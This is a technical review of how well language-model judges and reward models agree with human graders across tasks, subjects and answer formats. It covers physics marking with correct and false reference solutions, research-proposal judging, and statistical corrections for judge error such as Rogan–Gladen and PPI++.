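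Tiwari's results are better evidence that consistency differs from accuracy. LLaMA gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen, but LLaMA's scores were further from people's. The nine people agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.97, so unreliable human scores can't explain the judges' poor results. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, but at only 0.28 (LLaMA) and 0.34 (Qwen) with people's. The judges must therefore have shared some errors, which a school would miss if it checked one judge against the other.

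### Other tasks and languages

A broader comparison by Bavaresco and colleagues, *LLMs instead of human judges?* (2025), covered 11 judges and 20 language-processing tasks. According to Tiwari, agreement with people varied substantially between models, tasks and the properties being judged. Norman and colleagues note that the paper recommends checking a judge against human verdicts on the specific task before using it.

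Norman and colleagues used only English text. Citing Fu and Liu's *How reliable is multilingual LLM-as-a-judge?* (2025), they warn against applying their results to other languages, where they expect judges to fail in ways that English benchmarks can't reveal. A school that teaches in Spanish should therefore test its judge on Spanish answers, even if the judge ranks first in English.

### Judging research proposals

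Research planning is a hard test for a judge because nobody can look up which of two proposals is better, so the accepted answer has to come from experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduced a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with an experienced researcher's choice 60% of the time. The paper's estimate for other experienced researchers is 77%.

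Several models in this experiment also appear in Norman and colleagues' comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the correct answer in about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, but neither did clearly better than guessing on the research proposals, where even the experts have no correct answer to check.

The accepted answers are human scores for 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

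Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, one researcher's preference matched those of others who had scored the same proposals only 53% of the time. After discussion, the preferences matched 49% of the time overall and 68% of the time when the first researcher reported strong confidence. Anthropic explains that the project focused on cases where people agree because disagreement makes the right answer unclear. The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart.

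The 77% thus applies to researchers judging unusually clear cases. It may be slightly too high, because Baig and colleagues tested on the same data how well these filters raised agreement. They think it is more likely to be slightly too low, because for many pairs they had to compare scores from two researchers who may use the scale differently. The estimate is based on 85 pairs, so it could be off by eight or nine percentage points in either direction.

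Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in judgment rather than error. Baig and colleagues classified the reasons for disagreement that came up in the researchers' discussions. The most common, at 23%, was a difference in expectations, such as how widely a technique would work. Another 21% were differences in how researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility, and 17% were cases where one researcher had misread a proposal. A judge could therefore reason well and still lose points for disagreeing with the researcher whose preference became the accepted answer.

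### Whether any model beat guessing

Claude Fable 5's score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, chance produces a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If 19 models had preferences unrelated to the researchers', we would expect the best to score about 60%. Lucky scores are also more likely because the pairs overlap. They come from only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

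Fable 5's improvement with longer reasoning is harder to attribute to luck. When Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% at comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% at scoring one proposal at a time. Both tests used the same pairs, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that Fable 5 had some ability that it used only when it reasoned at length. None of the other models they tested this way improved in both settings.

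The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance, the lowest at about 41%. With scores this close to chance, the benchmark can't show whether judges keep their ranking when they evaluate research proposals. If the true differences between the models are small, their order on 92 pairs will be mostly luck. Baig and colleagues' results are more informative about how the models went wrong.

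Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, so the lower accuracy wasn't just a direct effect of position bias on the scores. Position bias may again be a sign that a judge can't tell the options apart.

The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. But when both proposals came from the same question, it seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although this test had only 18 pairs.

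Checking whether a response answers the question is useful in most of the judging that language models do, including on MT-Bench and when marking chemistry answers. Here the habit seems to have carried over to a task where it did harm, much as a human rater might apply one job's standard to the next.

Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as identifying which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such shortcuts might raise a judge's score with the same ten researchers but probably wouldn't help with different ones.

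A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little text and had no web search. The schedule supports the ten-minute figure, since the researchers had 90 minutes to score about 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts fairly quick expert opinions, and it can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

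### Judging research and doing it

Other benchmarks score models on results instead of opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how efficiently it designs experiments and learns from them. Sherburn reports that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human experts to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times.

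This is compatible with the poor results on research proposals. Baig and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, and a model that designs experiments finds out whether they worked, which a judge of proposals doesn't. *TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of what to study, whereas someone comparing two proposals has to decide which problem is more worth solving.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The tests measured how well models produce research, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models judge it. Still, they suggest that even within research, a high score for judging study designs isn't good evidence that a model can judge which questions matter.

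## How solving ability, answer format and training data change a model judge's accuracy

When a question has a definite answer, a model's ability to judge a response is closely linked to its ability to answer the question, because a judge that can work out the answer can check the response against it. This is one reason a judge's accuracy changes between domains. Two others are the form of the verdict and the judge's training examples.

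### Grading questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested how well LLM judges grade the correctness of responses. They used MT-Bench questions, correcting the wrong reference answers by hand, and added 160 new mathematics and reasoning questions from business and finance, with reference answers by human experts. Whether a judge could answer a question itself significantly affected how well its grades matched people's.

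This could make a judge much less accurate in one subject than in another, even if nothing else about the judge changed. Suppose a judge grades 95% of responses correctly when it can answer the question and 60% when it can't. If it can answer 70% of the school's history questions, its accuracy in history is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60, or about 85%. If it can answer only 40% of the chemistry questions, its accuracy there is 74%. Judges would also rank differently in the two subjects if one knew more history and another more chemistry. The school could detect the risk of a drop in chemistry without any marked chemistry work, because it needs only an answer key to test whether the judge can answer the questions.

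The link doesn't prove that knowing the answer makes grading accurate, because a confusing question might cause a model both to answer incorrectly and to misgrade responses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model did the grading, its results diverged substantially from the human examiners'. This could be because judges can't grade what they can't answer, or because the exam is hard to grade.

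### Correct and false solutions in physics

A better test keeps the questions the same and changes only whether the judge has the answer. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using five judges and 1,151 responses to questions from English school exams and university textbooks. Most questions were worth one or two marks. Each judge marked the responses with no solution, with the official solution and with a false one. A language model made the false solutions by altering the correct answers, for example by flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten.

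The table gives each judge's average error as a share of the marks available, followed by the rank correlation between its marks and people's.

| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: correct | Error: false | Correlation: no solution | Correlation: correct | Correlation: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
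| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Giving the judges correct solutions reduced every judge's error and halved the gap between the best and worst judges, from 0.093 to 0.047. This suggests that the judges had differed partly because some knew more of the answers than others. If a school uses a judge in a new subject, correct solutions should therefore make up for some of the knowledge the judge lacks.

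Judges graded much less accurately with a false solution than with none. On the 652 responses that people gave full marks, the judges' average error was between 0.29 and 0.60 with a false solution, compared with about 0.04 to 0.12 with a correct solution or none. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that judges defer to the reference instead of checking the physics. The judges may partly have been following instructions, though, because the prompts in both solution conditions told them to compare each response with the solution and to be strict.

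Yeadon and colleagues also say that false solutions left the rank order intact, which seems too strong because the correlations fell by 0.10 to 0.20. Differences in the marks available probably inflated the correlations to begin with. Each response answered a different question, and any marker will tend to give more marks on a four-mark question than on a one-mark question. If every question were worth one mark, GPT-5.2's error of 0.381 would limit its correlation to about 0.44, yet the reported figure is 0.64.

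GPT-3.5, an old language model, wrote the responses because the researchers had no student answers to these questions. Real students may make different mistakes, so Yeadon and colleagues regard the structured-question results as an upper bound on how well the judges would do in practice.

### Mistakes that remain with a correct solution

Giving a judge a correct solution also changes which mistakes it makes. Without solutions, all five judges in a study by Yeadon and colleagues gave full marks to 13 responses that people gave zero. One of these responses calculated the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool as about 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million, because it left out the pressure of the air above the water. Averaging the judges' marks would not have caught this error, because all five missed it.

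With correct solutions, only two such responses remained. But the number of responses that people gave full marks and every judge gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Judges were too rigid about rounding, estimates and alternative wording. For example, they rejected 9.361 yards when the textbook answer was 9.4.

These are small numbers, but the pattern is similar in law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts on answers to legal questions with the verdicts of people who had the official answers. The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of the answers that people rejected. About 28% of the judge's rejections were therefore mistakes, compared with about 1% of its acceptances.

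A school that gives its judge reference solutions should therefore have teachers recheck mainly the answers the judge rejects. It should also check those solutions and list acceptable alternatives, particularly for questions that ask for an estimate or an explanation.

### Short answers, essays and plots

The same physics study shows how much accuracy can vary within one subject. Besides the school and textbook questions, Yeadon and colleagues had judges mark 771 responses to university exam questions, 55 scripts of five short essays each, and 1,400 scientific plots. The table gives the range of rank correlations between individual judges' marks and human marks when the judges had no model solutions or essay marking guidance.

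| Work marked | Judges' correlation with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 0.72 to 0.85 | All three markers gave the same mark on 77% |
| University exam questions | 0.61 to 0.69 | Only the question setters marked |
| Essays | −0.01 to 0.15 | Average correlation of 0.05 |
| Plots | 0.84 to 0.91 | Average differences of 2.4 to 5.2 marks out of 70 |

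The task changes along with the format here. A marker can check a numerical answer against a correct value and a plot for sensible axes, units and labels, but has to weigh content, argument and style in an essay. Yeadon and colleagues think judges do best when the work has features that people and models can both relate to a stable standard.

The essay result is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because the people who marked the essays barely agreed with one another. We would expect even a perfect judge of essay quality to correlate at only about 0.47 with the average of five people's marks, and a fairly good judge, whose marks correlated at 0.6 with true quality, to correlate at 0.28. The five judges' average marks correlated at 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.34. That interval includes 0.28, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly good judge.

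In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually validate LLM judges by their correlation with human verdicts, which may themselves be inconsistent or measure something else. They give the example of SummEval, a benchmark of summaries whose human annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later papers tested LLM judges against those ratings but used different definitions of fluency and scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. Reliability figures from these papers may therefore describe different tasks.

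Example essays can bring a judge's marks closer to people's without making it better at telling good essays from bad. The judges were harsh at first, averaging 52 marks out of 100 where people averaged 66. After the researchers showed them essays at five levels of quality with their human marks, the error of the judges' combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2 marks, less than the average difference of 6.8 between two people. But the correlation with people's marks was still only 0.03. Given the spread of the human marks, a marker who gave every essay the human average without reading it would be off by only about 2.4 marks.

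The marked examples did correct differences in severity. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest error on the school and textbook questions but by far the largest on essays, at 25.1 marks compared with 9.6 for Grok 4.1. With the examples, Gemini's error fell to 3.4. Most of its error on essays therefore came from marking them with the wrong severity, which a few marked essays could correct. Those few essays couldn't show whether Gemini ranked the essays well.

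The plots have the opposite problem, since the conditions made a high correlation easier to get. Student submissions averaged 64 marks out of 70, while AI submissions averaged 41. That gap raises the correlation, much as adding fifty weak evaluators raised it in the school example. The human- and AI-written essays had almost the same average mark, so this effect did not raise the essay correlations. The judges also saw the notebook code that led up to each plot, whereas the human markers saw only the finished documents.

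### Yes-or-no verdicts and six-point scores

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) introduced software for testing judges on altered responses. Some alterations, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing or lengthening a response, should leave the verdict unchanged. Others, such as rewriting an acceptable response so that it breaks the rules, should reverse it. The table shows four judges' accuracy on four benchmarks, averaged over the tests for each benchmark.

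| Benchmark | Material | Verdict | Range of judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | Responses to requests that threaten public safety | Yes or no | 63% to 79% |
| HarmBench | Responses to harmful requests | Yes or no | 60% to 74% |
| PERSUADE | School students' essays | 1 to 6 | 37% to 53% |
| AgentHarm | Records of an AI agent's actions | Yes or no | 81% to 91% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges which appear stable on yes-or-no safety verdicts become substantially worse when they have to score on several levels. But the extra levels alone could explain most of the drop in accuracy, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right and only a sixth of six-point scores. If every verdict were equally common, the average accuracy on PERSUADE, which uses six-point scores, would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.37, compared with 0.30 on HarmBench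 and 0.41 on FORTRESS, which use yes-or-no verdicts.

The judges also ranked the essays well, even though they often missed the exact score. On a set of artificial essays spread across the six levels, they gave the exact score 58% to 77% of the time, but their rank correlations with the accepted scores were between 0.89 and 0.94.

In one test, the judges received exact duplicates of the original PERSUADE essays, and their average accuracy was apparently just 37.5%, lower than on paraphrased essays. This suggests that the low PERSUADE scores don't mainly reflect sensitivity to the alterations. Most tests used only ten essays, so differences between individual tests are very uncertain.

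For AI agents, the concern is the type of error a judge makes. Dev and colleagues edited agents' records to insert or remove violations. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 inserted violations, while the other judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 corrected records, while the others flagged 1 each. Dev and colleagues infer that performance on ordinary responses doesn't generalize to agents' records. That may be true, but differences of three records could easily be chance, and accuracy was higher on this benchmark than on the others. The Claude comparison is also between two different models, because Claude Opus 4.5 judged this benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the other three.

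### Looking for a shared evaluation core

A judge may give inconsistent verdicts in two formats because its assessment changed or because it converted the same assessment into an answer badly. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate these possibilities by examining the internals of five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. One model, Gemma-3-12B, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

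Feldhus and colleagues looked for the connections between a language model's internal components that affect its ratings. They wrote pairs of prompts that deserved opposite ratings, such as a favorable and an unfavorable review. For each connection, they estimated how much the rating would change if the connection carried the signal from the other prompt. They did this for ratings from 1 to 5 and again for verdicts such as yes or no. They call the connections that mattered in both formats the "Latent Evaluator" and those that mattered in only one the "Task Formatters".

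Judging seems to depend on a small part of each network. Across five models and five tasks, including grammar, sentence similarity and the preferences in RewardBench, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating in 21 of the 25 model-task combinations. The important components also overlapped considerably between tasks.

Feldhus and colleagues then switched off the shared part. The models' ratings collapsed, but in four of the five models, accuracy on factual questions generally fell less than when the researchers switched off an equally large random set of components. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, but only to 56% after random removal, so judging and knowledge seem to share components in that model.

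The researchers tested this more directly by moving an assessment from one format to another. They recorded the shared part's activity while a model processed a prompt that deserved five stars, then inserted that activity while the same model processed a yes-or-no prompt that should get a "No". If the shared part holds an assessment that works in any format, the answer should change to "Yes". The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

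| Model | Grammar | Logical inference | Sentence similarity | Reviews | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 4 | not reported | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

The transplant worked very well in Qwen2.5-7B, but fewer than half of the answers flipped in 16 of the 24 combinations. Feldhus and colleagues think the assessment was usually present and the output stage failed to use it, particularly when the answer had three possible labels. They support this with experiments in which moving the shared part's activity in a single direction did change the output, but they acknowledge that this activity might depend on the format. If a successful transplant supports the theory and a failed one is attributed to the output stage, no transplant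 result can be evidence against the theory. The results are strong evidence for a shared core in Qwen2.5-7B but only suggestive for the other models.

If the theory is right, changing the answer format can lower a judge's measured accuracy without changing its underlying assessment, and the fix is to read that assessment before the output stage distorts it. One simple method is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. Suppose a judge gives one essay a 40% chance of a 3, 35% of a 4 and 25% of a 5, and another a 45% chance of a 3, 35% of a 2 and 20% of a 1. The most likely score is 3 for both essays, but the weighted averages are 3.85 and 2.25.

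Feldhus and colleagues also read a score directly from the shared part. On small sets of preference data, this score did better than the stated answer for four of the five models, though the weighted average worked better for one-to-five-star reviews. Both methods require access that some commercial models don't provide. A school without that access can avoid most of the problem by testing its judge in the format it plans to use.

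### Judges trained on old questions and weaker answers

Developers often fine-tune a small model on examples of good judging, which can make it accurate at low cost. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this accuracy lasts when the questions or the models being judged change. They used two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 areas, including law, biology and history.

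Each test case was a pair of answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect. Some pairs came from weak models, which solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems, and others from strong models, which solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained judges on one kind of pair and tested them on both. They also compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to training questions with their accuracy on answers to unseen questions. A judge had to pick the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing independently each time would score about 25%.

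The table shows results for Mistral-24B on DeepScaleR after direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favor good judgments over bad ones.

| Training | Weak answers, familiar questions | Strong answers, familiar questions | Weak answers, new questions | Strong answers, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 37.7% | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Weak answers | 76.6% | 72.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
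| Strong answers | 73.8% | 79.1% | 66.3% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues trained each of three models by three methods. On new DeepScaleR questions, all nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers, by 3.6 points on average. They interpret this as a failure to generalize to stronger models. But before any training, the three models were also less accurate on strong models' answers, by 3.5 points on average, so those answers may just be harder to judge. In the model of the fifty evaluators, that added difficulty would be a domain effect. The nine judges ranked almost the same on weak and strong models' answers (rank correlation 0.96), but their accuracy varied so much that their order was easy to preserve.

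Compared with training on weak answers, training on strong answers raised accuracy on strong answers by an average of 4.1 points and lowered accuracy on weak answers by only 1.1. Someone building a judge for current models should therefore train it on those models' answers, even if it will sometimes judge answers from older ones.

Singh and colleagues also recommend updating an existing judge with further training, which they say removes most of the advantage of training a new one from scratch. Their accuracy table doesn't support that claim. On strong answers to new questions, judges trained from the start on strong answers were still about 4 points more accurate than judges trained on weak answers and then updated. The updated judges had less training on strong answers, so a longer update might close the gap.

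The drop in accuracy on new questions is clearer evidence of a limit to what judges learn from training. Trained judges were less accurate on new DeepScaleR questions than on ones from their training in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and by up to 10.2. The untrained models showed almost no difference, so the new questions weren't much harder. The trained judges may have learned the answers to the training questions, which would help them grade new responses to those questions. This would be another case of judges grading more accurately when they can answer the question themselves.

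Training on strong answers raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on strong answers by 41 points for questions it had seen in training and 32 points for new ones, so about three-quarters of the improvement transferred. A developer who tests a judge only on questions it was trained on will overestimate its accuracy on new ones, and can avoid this by keeping some questions out of the training data and testing on those.

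Losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, at 0.1 to 1.8 points for stronger answers and 1.2 to 4.5 points for new questions. The training and test questions came from the same 14 areas, so these results don't show that judges transfer well between subjects. A judge trained on history and tested on chemistry could lose much more.

### Reward models outside mathematics

Process reward models provide a closer test of whether accuracy transfers between subjects. They score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer, and developers have trained them mainly on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on about 150 MMLU-Pro questions from each subject.

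They used the reward models to choose among 16 solutions that a small language model had written for each question. The standard method without a reward model is a majority vote on the final answer. When a reward model is used, each solution's vote is weighted by the score of its lowest-scoring step. For example, if three solutions that answer "A" have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two that answer "B" have weights of 0.9 and 0.8, then "B" wins by 1.7 to 0.7. The table shows how many percentage points two mathematics-trained reward models added to the accuracy of a majority vote.

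| Subject | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| History | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The benefit mostly carried over to physics and chemistry, which involve calculation, and largely disappeared in other subjects. The smaller differences are weak evidence because there were so few questions per subject. The gain also measures judging accuracy only indirectly, because even a perfect reward model couldn't help if none of the 16 solutions were right or if the majority were already right.

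Law did have room for improvement, however. Zeng and colleagues trained a new reward model, VersaPRM, on solutions from all the MMLU-Pro subjects. In their main comparison for law, VersaPRM improved on a majority vote by 7.9 points and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM by 1.3. The mathematics-trained model had therefore missed differences between legal solutions that a reward model could detect.

Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than familiarity with multiple-choice questions. Zeng and colleagues trained one model on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The model trained on all subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. General knowledge may also matter, because a version that started from a model specialized in mathematics did worse. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its limited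 knowledge of other subjects.

This repair works by adding the new subjects to the training data. VersaPRM was tested on new questions, but its training data included other questions from every subject in the test, so the results don't show how well it would perform in a subject it wasn't trained on.

Extending the training data also depends on knowing the answers. Zeng and colleagues had a larger language model label the steps in the training solutions, using the correct final answers and definitions of good and bad steps. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of its verdicts on solutions it had labeled fully correct. Without the answers and definitions, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. The check covered only 30 such solutions, and the researchers removed the answers and definitions together, so it's unclear which mattered more. Still, a developer training a reward model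 for a new subject this way would probably need questions with known answers in that subject.

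## Estimating an evaluator's accuracy in a new domain

A school that moves an evaluator to chemistry also needs some chemistry answers with known marks. The evaluator's results from earlier subjects can reduce the number needed, and the school can calculate by how much.

### Counting old results as marked answers

The evaluator that scored 90% in history had a predicted accuracy of 68% in chemistry, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Suppose teachers mark 50 chemistry answers and the evaluator matches them on 30. The estimate from those answers alone would be 60%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

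To combine the two results, the school can ask how many chemistry answers would give an estimate as precise as its prediction. For a predicted accuracy p with a standard deviation s, both written as fractions, the number is

n₀ = p(1 − p)/s² − 1

With p at 0.68 and s at 0.052 (the unrounded value), n₀ is about 80. The prediction therefore counts as 80 chemistry answers, of which the evaluator got 68%, or 54.4, right. Adding the real answers gives

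(54.4 + 30) / (80 + 50) = 0.65

So the new estimate is 65%, and its standard deviation is about 4 points.

Before the history test, the school knew that evaluators average 65% in chemistry and that their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. By the same formula, that knowledge is equivalent to about 70 of those 80 answers. Testing the evaluator on 100 history answers added only about 10.

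The school should also check whether the new result is compatible with the prediction. If the prediction is right, scores on 50 answers should have a standard deviation of about 8 points around 68%, so a score of 60% is unremarkable. A score of 40% would be more than three standard deviations below the prediction. The formula would still combine 68% and 40% into an estimate of 57%, but the school would do better to conclude that its prediction was wrong.

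### If the average in chemistry is unknown

The prediction of 68% is the chemistry average of 65% plus about three points for this evaluator. If the school is only guessing at the average, the prediction is much less precise. The table shows the effect of a guess with a standard deviation of 10 points. The old evidence then counts for as much as 16 chemistry answers instead of 80. In each row, the evaluator gets 60% of the new answers right.

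| Chemistry answers marked | Estimate if the average is known | Estimate if the average is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% ± 5 | 68% ± 11 |
| 10 | 67% ± 5 | 65% ± 9 |
| 50 | 65% ± 4 | 62% ± 6 |
| 200 | 62% ± 3 | 61% ± 3 |

(The figures after ± are standard deviations.)

A guess at an evaluator's accuracy in a new domain can easily be off by 10 points. The seven LLM judges tested on both JudgeBench and its adversarial counterpart scored an average of 30.7 points lower on the adversarial version, although the underlying tasks were similar.

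Having other evaluators mark the same 50 answers would help estimate the average, though if those answers happened to be unusually hard, all the evaluators would score lower. The average doesn't matter when choosing between two evaluators, because it raises or lowers both predictions equally.

### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes the school wants to know what share of its students' answers are right, not how accurate the evaluator is. The evaluator's pass rate is a biased estimate of that share, because the evaluator passes some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Its sensitivity is the proportion of right answers it passes, and its specificity is the proportion of wrong answers it rejects. The observed pass rate is then

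observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction can be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. In an earlier validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

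Much of this uncertainty arises because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none had tested positive, and about −1%, an impossible value, if two had.

### Carrying error rates into a new subject

The correction also requires error rates that apply to the cases at hand. Suppose the school measured a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 in history, but the evaluator's true values in chemistry are 0.80 and 0.70. If 20% of the chemistry answers are right, the evaluator will pass

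0.80 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.40

or 40% of them. Correcting this with the history error rates gives

(0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.33

The "corrected" rate of 33% is closer to the truth than 40% but still 13 points too high. The size and direction of the mistake depend on the true rate:

| True share of right answers | Observed pass rate | Corrected with history error rates | Corrected with chemistry error rates |
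|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 53% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 73% | 80% |

Running the evaluator on more answers won't fix this. If we treat the history error rates as exact, the 95% confidence interval from 2,000 answers would run from about 30% to 36% around the estimate of 33%, which excludes the true 20%.

An evaluator with the history error rates should pass between 15% and 90% of any set of answers, so a pass rate of 10% on a large set would show that the error rates had changed. Edwards and colleagues suggest that impossible results like this may mean the validation data don't apply to the new setting. But the 40% in the example is within the possible range, so the check would not reveal the problem.

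### Judges with different error rates for different models

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for LLM judges and derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They show that the correction still works when the true rate changes between the old and new cases, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They tested it on people's preferences between chatbot answers, measuring the judge's error rates on a random 10% of the pairs. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But the labeled pairs came from the same set as the others, so the experiment didn't test transfer.

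Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives evidence that a judge's error rates change with both the subject and the model that wrote the answers. Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. For answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.52 in mathematics and 0.38 in biology.

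The correction also divides by J, so when J is small, any mistake in the error rates has a large effect. The table shows Fiedler's estimates of how many percentage points more accurate Gemma was than Qwen, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction uses the same error rates for both models. The separate correction uses PPI++ with labels for each model's own answers.

| Subject | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate correction |
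|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse. Its 95% interval, from −49 to −19, would have led a reader to conclude that Qwen was far better, when Gemma was actually ahead. The separate correction correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

The shared correction did harm even in mathematics, where the small difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models only as warning signs. He recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and stating whether the same error rates were used for every model.

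### Using a few teacher-marked answers

PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, makes an estimate from a small sample of local labels and adjusts it using the evaluator's verdicts. Suppose teachers mark a random 100 of 2,000 chemistry answers and find that 24 are right. The evaluator passed 44 of those 100 answers but only 40% of all 2,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too many right answers. PPI++ therefore lowers the 24% estimate by a fraction of the four-point difference. With the chemistry error rates in the example above, the best fraction is about a third, which gives 22.7%.

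If the evaluator is poor, the best fraction is close to zero and the school relies on the teachers' marks. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that PPI++ is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for right-or-wrong verdicts.

Here the evaluator's verdicts on the other 1,900 answers help only as much as about 20 extra teacher-marked answers would. If the evaluator had kept the error rates it had in history, they would help as much as about 70. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an evaluator is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correcting for its errors can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

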